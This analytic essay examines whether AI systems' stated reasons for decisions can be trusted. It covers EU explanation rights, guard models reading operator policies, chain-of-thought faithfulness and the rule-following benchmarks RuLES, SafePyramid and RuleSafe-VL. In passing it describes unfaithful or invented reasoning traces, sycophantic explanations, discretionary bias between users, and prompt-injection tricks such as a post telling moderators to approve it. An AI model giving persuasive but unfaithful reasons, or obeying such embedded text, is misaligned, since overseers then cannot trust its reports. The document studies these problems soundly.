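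People use these routes often. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In the same period, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so nearly all of this moderation applies a private rule set, as the pharmacy does.

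These figures are good evidence that contesting decisions corrects many mistakes. They are weaker evidence that giving reasons helps, because the Act requires both reasons and appeals, and nobody has separated their effects. The 30% is also not an overall error rate, since users choose which decisions to appeal.

The Act also supports audits by outsiders. Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that anyone can search the database by platform or type of restriction and download the records. The records don't include the posts, so a researcher can count how often a platform cites a ban on medical advice but can't check whether the posts gave any. Researchers may be able to get access to the posts through a separate procedure in the Act.

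The EU's AI Act contains a broader but vaguer right. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the wording. A person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Several conditions apply:

- An organisation made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
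- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

Unlike Article 17, Article 86 has no list of required contents. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. BEUC argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the standard set by a ruling under EU data-protection law. In that case, a company had refused to explain why a woman failed an automated credit check for a phone contract, citing trade secrets among other grounds. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. BEUC also argues that companies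 should offer explanations without waiting for a request.

The Article 86 right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. A July amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the Act's Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Because the right concerns decisions by high-risk systems, it is uncertain whether anyone can enforce it before then. Even after that date, the amended Act will generally cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Read literally, this would leave many existing credit-scoring systems outside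 Article 86.

Neither duty would normally cover the pharmacy assistant's answers, because a chat reply doesn't restrict anything the user has posted and answering a question about a leaflet isn't a credit decision. But the reasons given under both laws are meant to let someone challenge the result, and the pharmacy could adopt that standard voluntarily. How well the pharmacy can meet the standard depends on how the system produces its reasons.

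### How a system produces its reason

Since each token depends on the ones before it, it matters whether the reason comes before or after the decision. Let $x$ be the rules and the user's message, $d$ the decision and $r$ the reason. The probability of producing both is

$$P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid x, r) \quad \text{if the reason comes first,}$$

$$P(d \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, d) \quad \text{if the decision comes first.}$$

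When the 16-year-old asks for the leaflet dose, an assistant that gives its reason first might write, "The user is 16, so rule C applies. The leaflet gives the dose, so rule B lets me repeat it." These sentences become part of the model's input when it writes its reply, and can make it more likely to mention the pharmacist. The formula doesn't guarantee this influence. If $P(d \mid x, r)$ is the same for every $r$, the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

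When the decision comes first, the assistant gives the dose and names the leaflet but doesn't mention the pharmacist. The pharmacy then asks for a reason, and the model writes, "I gave the dose because it appears in the official leaflet." Since $P(d \mid x)$ doesn't contain $r$, this sentence can't have influenced the reply. Its only link to the decision is that the model has the rules, the message and the reply in its input and can look for a rule that fits. If the assistant had refused, the model could have cited rule A just as easily. Deciding first saves compute, because the pharmacy can generate explanations only for the replies that someone questions.

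A structured verdict replaces free prose with fixed fields. A checker that reviewed the faulty reply could return this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | C |
| Evidence in the user's message | "I'm 16" |
| Fault in the reply | No mention of a pharmacist |
| Exception considered | B, which permits the leaflet dose |
| Verdict | Breach |

An ordinary program can confirm that rule C exists, that the user's message contains the words "I'm 16", and that no verdict of "breach" has an empty rule field. It can't confirm that the checker has understood the rule. The format still helps reviewers find gaps, because an empty field is easier to notice than an exception missing from free prose. The order of the fields matters for the same reason as before. The verdict comes last, so the model computes it with the rule and the evidence already in its input. If the operator moved the verdict to the top,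 the model would write the other entries afterwards, as an explanation of a verdict it had already given.

In the last method, the reason comes from a symbolic engine, a program that applies explicit if-then rules to facts, instead of from the language model. For the pharmacy, a first step would extract facts from the message, such as "under 18: yes". The engine would then apply rule C, add the referral to the reply and print a sentence the pharmacy had written in advance: "You told us that you are under 18, so please ask a pharmacist." The same rule selects both the action and the sentence, so the engine can't cite a rule it didn't apply.

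This is the closest link between reason and decision in any of these methods, but it holds only after the facts reach the engine. If the user writes "I'm in year 11" and the extraction step misses what that implies, rule C never applies. The reply then omits the referral and gives no sign that anything went wrong. The engine also can't decide a case that no rule covers, whereas a language model could at least attempt an answer.

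### Guard models that read the policy

The forum's moderator could be a guard model that reads the pharmacy's policy at inference. In SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues describe ShieldLM as an early guard that accepts rules from its user. Later ones include DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Zhang and colleagues observe that these guards differ widely in how they handle a policy and in what they return, so a buyer can't assume that a guard will name the broken rule just because it reads the buyer's policy.

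Some fine-tuned guards can't return a list of broken rules, so testers ask about one rule at a time and combine the answers. This ties each answer to a rule, which is useful for an audit, but the links between rules can get lost. A guard given only rule A would flag the customer's post about the leaflet, because the permission is in rule B.

DynaGuard's developers also built DynaBench, a test in which a guard decides whether a conversation violates a policy of several rules. These include "Never use emojis" and an instruction to thank the customer when signing off. Zhang and colleagues object that checking such rules is closer to general instruction-following than to enforcing a safety policy. The objection is fair for a test of safety, but a business that wants its own rules enforced may care about both safety rules and rules like these.

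OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a pair of open models that classify content under a policy the developer supplies. The developer gives the model the policy together with a message, a reply or a whole chat. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a classification, and the developer can read the reasoning trace to see how the model reached its decision.

Changing the policy takes only an edit, but OpenAI had to train the models to read policies well. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that OpenAI made them by further training its general gpt-oss models. This training raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3% on a test that counts an answer only if it is right under every supplied policy. OpenAI also trained the models to put system instructions above the developer's, and the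 developer's above the user's. This ranking matters when the text under review contains its own instructions, such as a forum post that ends "moderators should approve this".

This flexibility has two drawbacks. OpenAI found that a dedicated classifier, trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, can still outperform a guard that reasons from the policy. Reasoning is also slow and expensive. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, examines. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. With this arrangement, a fast classifier would make most decisions to leave content alone, and an auditor looking for missed violations would have no written reasoning for those decisions.

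The reasoning also needs checking. OpenAI did not directly train the content of the models' reasoning traces, partly because developers may want to monitor them for signs of how a model reaches its decisions. The traces can therefore contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. A trace about the forum post might cite a general ban on medical advice that the pharmacy never adopted.

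Someone with the policy open would notice this quickly, but a customer who received only the trace might not. An operator who owes people reasons would therefore do better to send a rule number and a quotation instead of the trace. gpt-oss-safeguard can produce structured output, so the operator can ask it for both and have a program check them before sending.

### A symbolic engine for uncertainty

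Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, built a small working engine for deciding how a system should respond when a language model's answer may be wrong. The engine selects its reasons from templates. It expresses uncertainty in verbal categories rather than percentages because people often misread probabilities. It uses Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from facts and rules written by the programmer.

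GPT-4o first answers the question. A separate program, the tagger, then labels the answer's uncertainty low, medium or high, using signs such as disagreement between repeated answers, the model's token probabilities, and hedging words like "might". Finally, the Prolog engine uses the label to look up one action and one reason. Each rule also has a moral principle attached.

| Uncertainty tag | Principle | Action | Reason given to the user |
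|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Responsibility | Full answer with a disclaimer | The result rests on available data and is a recommendation, not a final judgment |
| Medium | Deference | Partial answer with a reference | Confidence is limited, so check with a human expert |
| High | Precaution | Warning and referral | Uncertainty is high, so consult a qualified expert before acting |

Anyone can read these rules, and changing the policy means editing a few lines. An auditor would also need a record of each version, as the paper's own two listings of the rules show. The second listing treats a low tag differently, having the system respond "confidently" and tell the user that the model had high confidence. Whether a user's complaint about a missing disclaimer was valid would therefore depend on which version was in use.

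The engine's reason always matches the rule it applied, but whether that reason is true depends on the tagger. If the 16-year-old got a fluent answer that quoted the leaflet, the tagger would probably find no hedging and label it low. The user would then see a general disclaimer. Their age would play no part, because the engine doesn't receive it.

Atf and Lewis tested the system on 20 invented prompts, half clinical and half legal. The engine found an action for every prompt, but the tagger chose the correct label for only half of them. Always answering "medium" would have scored 40%, since eight prompts were designed to have medium uncertainty. In the ten cases the tagger got wrong, the user would have received a clear reason correctly derived from a wrong label. In one of these, the tagger raised a low-uncertainty answer to medium because of the phrase "may not be reliable in this case".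 The test also simplified the design, as the tagger worked by matching keywords and GPT-4o gave one answer to each prompt instead of five, which left no disagreement to measure.

One of the paper's two research questions is whether a plain explanation beside each rule improves users' trust and how well that trust is calibrated. No users took part in the test, so it couldn't measure either. Atf and Lewis scored the explanations with a readability formula and found them fairly difficult to read. They write that a user study is still needed to show whether such short reasons are enough for informed consent in clinical settings.

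Because every answer was labeled with one of a fixed set of actions, Atf and Lewis could audit how the system treated prompts about men and women. It issued a warning and referral for 25% of the prompts that described a man and for none that described a woman. With so few prompts, one or two cases could produce that gap. The paper is also inconsistent about the remedy, since hiding the person's sex removes the gap entirely in one passage and leaves 11% in another. Still, auditors could find the difference only by comparing records across prompts, because each man who received a warning would have seen a correctly chosen sentence about high uncertainty.

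## The case against: stated reasons persuade whether or not they are true

Most systems lack a symbolic engine's link between reason and decision, because the language model that makes the decision also writes the reason. Sceptics argue that such a reason can win a reader over whatever produced the decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rationale is more generated text, which the model produces in the same way as the answer.
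2. Nothing in that process guarantees that the text reports what caused the answer.
3. Developers train models towards text that people approve of.
4. A rationale can therefore make a reader more confident without carrying any information about whether the answer is right.

### More text from the same process

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its answer is "simply another execution of the language model". A real account of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind it, and Sarkar argues that the model has no access to a record of these. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had checked by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its reply that they were, and that legal databases contained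 them, was no better grounded than its original output.

Sarkar adds that if a model can't access information about its own processing, its explanation can't reflect that processing even in principle. That condition is doubtful, because attention lets the computation at later tokens draw on intermediate results from earlier ones, and Anthropic found a case in which a step Claude wrote down matched its internal activity. But the sceptical argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing guarantees a match.

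*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is likely to differ from the computation behind its answer. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, whereas a written explanation follows one line of reasoning in order. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones. The explanation would mention only one of these routes, and deleting that step might not change the answer, because the other routes still lead to 12.

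They call a chain of thought faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- **Soundness.** The steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.
- **Causal relevance.** Replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- **Completeness.** The text discloses every factor that mattered, though it needn't match the computation piece by piece.

This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful. The pharmacy assistant's sentence about the leaflet could be sound and still fail the other two conditions. Barez and colleagues worry that people overlook such failures. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

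Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object even to the term "reasoning trace", because it suggests that the text means the same thing to the model as to a reader. Their group trained transformers on mazes, pairing each maze with a record of a search algorithm's steps and the path it found. In some versions, the steps came from a different maze. These models still found correct paths with high accuracy. Intermediate text can therefore improve answers even when its content is wrong for the problem.

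A maze solver trained on search records is very different from a general model applying a pharmacy's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their argument to raw traces and set aside explanations written afterwards, so the maze result provides little evidence about the assistant's sentence to the customer. Asking for reasons can also change the decision they are supposed to explain. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, found that between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied changed when a rationale was requested before the answer.

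### Approval and confidence

The third step is that the human ratings used in training reward an explanation's plausibility directly and its faithfulness only by accident. A person rating a model's responses can tell whether an explanation is clear and sensible but can't see the computation behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) attributes the plausibility of models' explanations partly to training for coherent, helpful text and partly to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users.

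This step applies better to rationales than to traces. Kambhampati and colleagues note that developers typically reward only the final answer, not the intermediate text. Training therefore doesn't directly push traces to be pleasing, but it doesn't directly reward their accuracy either.

A simple formula makes the conclusion precise. After reading a convincing reason, a careful reader should update the odds that the answer is right as follows:

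$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{convincing})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose the assistant is right nine times in ten, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If it gives a convincing reason for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, seeing a convincing reason doesn't change the odds, and a reader who feels more confident after reading it has made a mistake. If only 19% of the wrong answers came with a convincing reason, right answers would be five times as likely as wrong ones to have one, and seeing one would raise the odds to 45 to 1.

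The first three steps of the argument don't determine this fraction. A model might write better reasons for right answers because good evidence for them is easier to find. The fraction also depends on the reader, since a doctor may notice a flaw that a patient would miss, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. The sceptics therefore need experiments with people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports one, and describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative".

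The evidence for the second step is also disputed. Many experiments plant a hint in the question and count a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list every influence. They don't claim that all traces are faithful. In either case, an auditor who reads the trace to learn what influenced the answer will miss whatever it leaves out.

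### An explanation as a way to check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, are sceptical of most explanations for a different reason. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They judge whether it helps by complementary performance, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. For a single decision, they consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant".

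Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws a path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found it. This check can confirm that there is a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. If the task were instead to pick the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each one.

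Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. An AI that wrongly rates a film review as positive may highlight admiring phrases that do appear in the review but don't prove it is positive overall. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, and the person may then reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies. Explanations clearly produced complementary performance in only five, the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. The results were already public when they made that judgment, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a system.

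### The reply: a reader can check a reason without knowing the cause

People who favour rationales can also use the maze example. When the rules are explicit, a pharmacist with the rules and the leaflet can check a rationale like the path on the maze, however the model produced it. This argument holds only for readers who have the means to check, which a customer without the leaflet does not.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating explanations in general as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning. For example, a medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Sarkar also accepts that generated explanations can help users assess an answer, as long as the interface warns them that the text doesn't describe how the model produced the answer.

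People's explanations of themselves seem to support the reply in part, because they support accepting reasons as justifications but not as reports of causes. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people explain a statement by giving reasons that would make it sensible if the reasons were true, not by reporting their neural activity. But *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns, citing research on people, that they can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly manipulated.

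Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict their own proposal. A pharmacist who has checked a dose against the rules and the leaflet can safely hand it over, even if the assistant found it some other way. Their warning makes more sense when nobody has checked the claims, or when someone uses the explanation to repair the system.

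### What a sound justification leaves out

A justification can be correct and still omit a rule that applies, as the assistant's citation of rule B omits rule C. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when models apply policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trading rules. In one example, two reasoning traces end in the correct decision to reject a claim. One bases the rejection on a missed deadline, even though a waiver excuses it. The other accounts for the waiver and bases the rejection on lack of coverage.

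Across six open models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds in their traces, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the weakest. The standard is strict, since a trace can fail for omitting a required condition even if what it includes is enough to justify the decision. But telling the models to cover every condition reduced the average by only about two points. An operator can't easily leave the check to another model. The best of 18 existing evaluators scored 57.26% at telling complete from incomplete grounds among correct answers, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

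Omissions also matter to people who want to change a decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it is refused again.

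An explanation can generally lead to a different outcome only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on requests that had been refused for several reasons. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant refused. The five strongest commercial models cited enough in 92% to 99% of cases, but their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. All 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 points when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

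A complete justification would solve these problems, but it still wouldn't show what caused the decision. Suppose the assistant cites the leaflet for a dose it actually remembers from training, and the two happen to match. If the manufacturer revises the leaflet, the assistant may keep giving the old dose with the same citation. A pharmacist could catch the error by checking the new reply, but earlier checks would have found nothing wrong.

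Unequal treatment is harder to catch, because every reply may pass. Rule B says that the assistant *may* repeat a leaflet dose, so refusing to do so also follows the rules. Suppose two adults ask the same question, and the assistant is more helpful to people who write fluently:

| Customer | Reply | Stated reason | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes fluently | Gives the leaflet dose and names the leaflet | Rule B allows it | None |
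| Makes spelling mistakes | Gives no dose | Rule A forbids stating a dose | None |

A pharmacist who checked each reply separately would approve both. Someone would have to send the same question in both styles, or compare many records, to discover that spelling made the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that useful explanations can hide this kind of systematic bias. The danger is greatest where the rules allow discretion. If rule B said "must" instead of "may", the second reply would break it and an ordinary check would expose the problem.

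### What each side has to show

Sceptics have good grounds for saying that a model's stated reasons aren't guaranteed to be true. To show that these reasons are a poor basis for trust, they need evidence that the reasons often omit or misstate what led to the answer, and that people accept wrong answers with reasons almost as readily as right ones. Evidence of the first alone wouldn't be enough, because a pharmacist can check a dose without knowing what led the model to suggest it.

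Defenders need to show that models apply the rules reliably, that their rationales mention every rule and fact relevant to the case, and that readers with limited time use the rationales to catch mistakes. Showing that readers trust the assistant more wouldn't be enough, since the sceptics predict that too. Anyone who wants to use rationales to predict the next decision, or to certify that customers receive equal treatment, also needs evidence of what causes the decisions, which they could get by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the decision changes.

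## Do models follow the rules they are given?

Models apply written rules either when writing a reply, as the pharmacy's assistant does, or when judging a finished one, as a guard model does. The assistant can take shortcuts that a guard can't. If it ends every reply with "please ask a pharmacist", it will never break rule C, even if it never detects a user's age. A guard has to work out whether the user is under 18 to tell whether a missing referral broke the rule. But a guard can check the rules one at a time, while the assistant has to satisfy all of them in a single reply.

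A model may be good at judging whether text breaks a rule but bad at following the rule itself, or the reverse. For example, it can recognise a jailbreak prompt as harmful and still comply with it, a gap that SAGE is designed to close. Readers of an adherence score therefore need to know whether the model was judging or following the rules.

### Simple rules in 2023

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models follow rules in what they write. Its benchmark, RuLES, has 14 short scenarios inspired by computer security and children's games. Of the 19 rules in these scenarios, nine forbid something, such as repeating a secret key, and ten require something, such as answering with a set phrase. The model is given the rules at the start of the conversation and must then answer up to three test messages without breaking them.

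A short program checks each reply by searching for particular text. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it matches only the wording. If the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", the reply passes even though it reveals the password.

The 1,695 test cases range from unrelated chat to plain requests to break a rule and to tricks, such as announcing that a rule has changed. Almost all the models, including more than 100 open ones, failed a substantial share of the cases. GPT-4 came close to a perfect score but failed 93 cases, 18 of which involved no trick. Moving the rules from the user message to the system message changed the scores of models that support both by at most half a point out of ten.

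The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which their developers had tuned for safety, scored lower than the untuned versions. Training a model to avoid harm evidently didn't teach it to follow an operator's rules. But when Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 475 easy examples of refusing to break a rule, its score rose from 4.33 to 8.28 out of ten. The examples closely resembled some of the test cases, which inflates the higher score, but the model also got much better at resisting tricks that the examples didn't contain.

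### Programs, judges and sets of broken rules

A program can check for a secret key or count words, but it can't determine whether a reply is condescending, so testers usually use a model to judge rules of that kind, as SpecBench does with GPT-4.1. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge the same replies. A model's score varied by an average of 7.1 percentage points depending on the judge. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual verdicts, but because about 90% of items passed, much of that agreement could have come from chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64). All three judges still ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, and the judges in the SpecBench study also largely agreed on how to rank the models they scored.

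When the model being tested is the judge, testers compare the set of rules it reports as broken with the set actually broken. In the pharmacy case, the reply to the 16-year-old breaks only the rule about mentioning a pharmacist, so the true set is {C}. Suppose a guard reports {A, C}.

| Measure | Result for the answer {A, C} |
|---|---|
| Verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" | Correct |
| Recall (share of broken rules that the guard found) | 1 of 1 |
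| Precision (share of reported breaches that are real) | 1 of 2 |
| F1 (a combined measure, 2 × precision × recall ÷ their sum) | 0.67 |
| Exact match | Failed |

The guard found every breach, but only half of its flags were correct. Exact match is the relevant measure for a pharmacy that wants to repair faulty replies as well as withhold them.

### SafePyramid: from single rules to invented frameworks

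SafePyramid, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests models as judges in this way. Its 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot cover ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

- **Level 0, single rules.** Each rule stands alone. About half are distractors, which concern the same topic but which nothing in the conversation triggers. A policy has 16.1 rules on average, of which the chatbot breaks 5.5.
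- **Level 1, exceptions and conditions.** The same policy gains rules that waive or tighten others, which brings the average to 28.7 rules, with 6.3 broken.
- **Level 2, invented frameworks.** The policy keeps this structure, but fictional concepts defined in the text replace the familiar ones, so a model can't fall back on what it learned about safety in training. The average is 33.0 rules, with 6.8 broken.

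Since exact match is so strict, Zhang and colleagues also give partial credit. Let $G$ be the true set of broken rules, $FP$ the number of rules that the model wrongly reports and $FN$ the number that it misses. For a threshold $\tau$, the answer counts as a match if

$$\max(FP, FN) \le (1-\tau)\,|G|.$$

The rule matching rate is the share of cases that match, averaged over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At 1.0 it is the same as exact match. If a case has six broken rules and the model misses one and wrongly reports another, the four thresholds allow 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 errors of each kind, so the answer matches at the first two and scores 0.5. The pharmacy answer {A, C} scores 0 because that case has one broken rule, so the loosest threshold allows only 0.3 of an error.

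A further measure, the rule disagreement rate, counts individual mistakes. It divides all the wrongly reported and missed rules by the number of rules in either set, added up over all cases:

$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\sum_i (FP_i + FN_i)}{\sum_i |P_i \cup G_i|},$$

where $P_i$ is the set that the model reports for case $i$. Lower is better. The pharmacy answer on its own would score 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten frontier models and five guards. The table gives exact matches for the two strongest frontier models and the strongest guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

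| Model | How it received the policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average matching rate, 54.2%, although Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set more often on Levels 0 and 2. These figures exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

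A model can get these low percentages and still judge most rules correctly. On Level 0, GPT-5.5's disagreement rate was only 10.3%. Exact match also gets harder as a policy gets longer, even if the model is no worse at any one rule. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $K$ rules right with probability $p^K$. GPT-5.5's 54.0% over 16.1 rules corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.962. With the same $p$, it would get 33% on the longer policies of Level 1, close to the 35.3% it achieved.

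Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between these levels to the exceptions and conditions, but for GPT-5.5 the extra length could account for all of it. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 30.4%, and 32% for Grok-4.3, which scored 19.3%, so exceptions do seem to have made the task harder for those models. On Level 2 it predicts 28% for GPT-5.5, more than twice the actual 12.9%, which suggests that unfamiliar concepts add difficulty of their own. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats errors as independent and they aren't really.

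The answer key may also contain errors. Models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may be right. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure how often trained human moderators would find the exact set.

### Reading rules and combining them

For the lower rows of the table, the testers asked about one rule at a time and included the other parts of the policy that affect it. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average matching rate from 23.6% to 52.4%, nearly as high as GPT-5.5's.

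Most of that gain came from policies with interacting rules. On Level 0, where each rule stands alone, the guard's exact matches rose by about 8 points. On Level 1, where the rules interact, they rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The guard could therefore apply a rule reasonably well, even one with an exception, as long as someone else had worked out which rules belonged together. It couldn't find those connections in a policy of 29 rules and keep track of them all.

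GPT-5.5's average barely rose, from 54.2% to 55.5%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that frontier models have less trouble with whole policies. But GPT-5.5's matching rate fell from 70.7% to 64.5% on Level 0 and rose from 56.8% to 69.9% on Level 1, so even a frontier model handled exceptions much better when the testers had organised the policy for it. The procedure didn't help GPT-5.5 at all on Level 2, since sorting the rules doesn't teach a model what an invented term means.

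An operator can do this sorting once, when writing the policy, but then has to run the guard about 30 times for each conversation. Another option is to have the model reason more. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum increased its matching rate by 5.5 points on Level 1 and 14.5 on Level 2, but had little effect on Level 0. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, which lets a model work through a task in several steps, raised its average from 55.2% to 60.4% on a sample of 900 cases.

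The typical mistakes differ by level. With single rules, models often match keywords without checking who said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. Smaller models make similar errors with artificial trigger words, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), even though they follow 85% to 96% of such rules overall. On Level 1, a common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition. For example, a guard might accept a dose under rule B because the user mentioned the leaflet, although the assistant took the dose from somewhere else. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a condition as broken when the condition only served to determine whether another rule was broken.

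### RuleSafe-VL: four stages of a moderation decision

SafePyramid scores only the final set of rules, so researchers have to infer where a judgment went wrong. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test the steps of a judgment separately. They broke down public moderation policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 basic rules and 92 relations between rules, and assembled 2,166 cases, each an image with text.

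The rules can relate to each other in four ways. One rule can override another, as rule B overrides rule A. One can act as a gate, so that another applies only if the first is met, just as the referral in rule C depends on the user's age. One can shift another's threshold, for example by replacing a ban with a warning label. Or two rules can both apply without affecting each other.

Ten models attempted four tasks, and two human experts did the same ones on a subset of the cases. Most scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

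| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules that a case activates | 69.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect each other | 64.8 (Gemini 3.1) | 86.7 |
| Decide whether there is enough information to judge | 64.5 (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 88.9 |
| Judge the case once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.5 |
| Judge the same case correctly in every context | 35.4% (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 84.2% |

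The last row is a stricter score for the fourth task. A model gets credit only if it judges an item correctly in every context tested. For example, an injury photo may be acceptable in medical teaching but unacceptable in a feed for children. Experts get every context right most of the time, so the models' low scores can't be due to policies that are too vague to follow.

Models again struggle with relations between rules, especially models tuned for safety. LLaVAGuard-7B had the highest score at recognising prohibited content (83.7) but scored 0 at recognising that one rule overrides another. A moderator like that would spot an injury but miss the exception for news reporting. The relations task uses only the policy text, so images can't explain this result, though they may well make the other tasks harder. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found that models' success at following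 system messages in text-only conversations didn't carry over to conversations with images in which the user's request conflicted with the system message.

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of helping nine of the models decide whether a case contained enough information. The first was to give them the basic rules and relations explicitly, in addition to the policy text they already had. Eight models improved, but the largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.8. The second was a prompt to reason through the case before answering. The largest gain was 2.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.4. The highest score with either kind of help was 66.9, which was 22 points below the experts' score.

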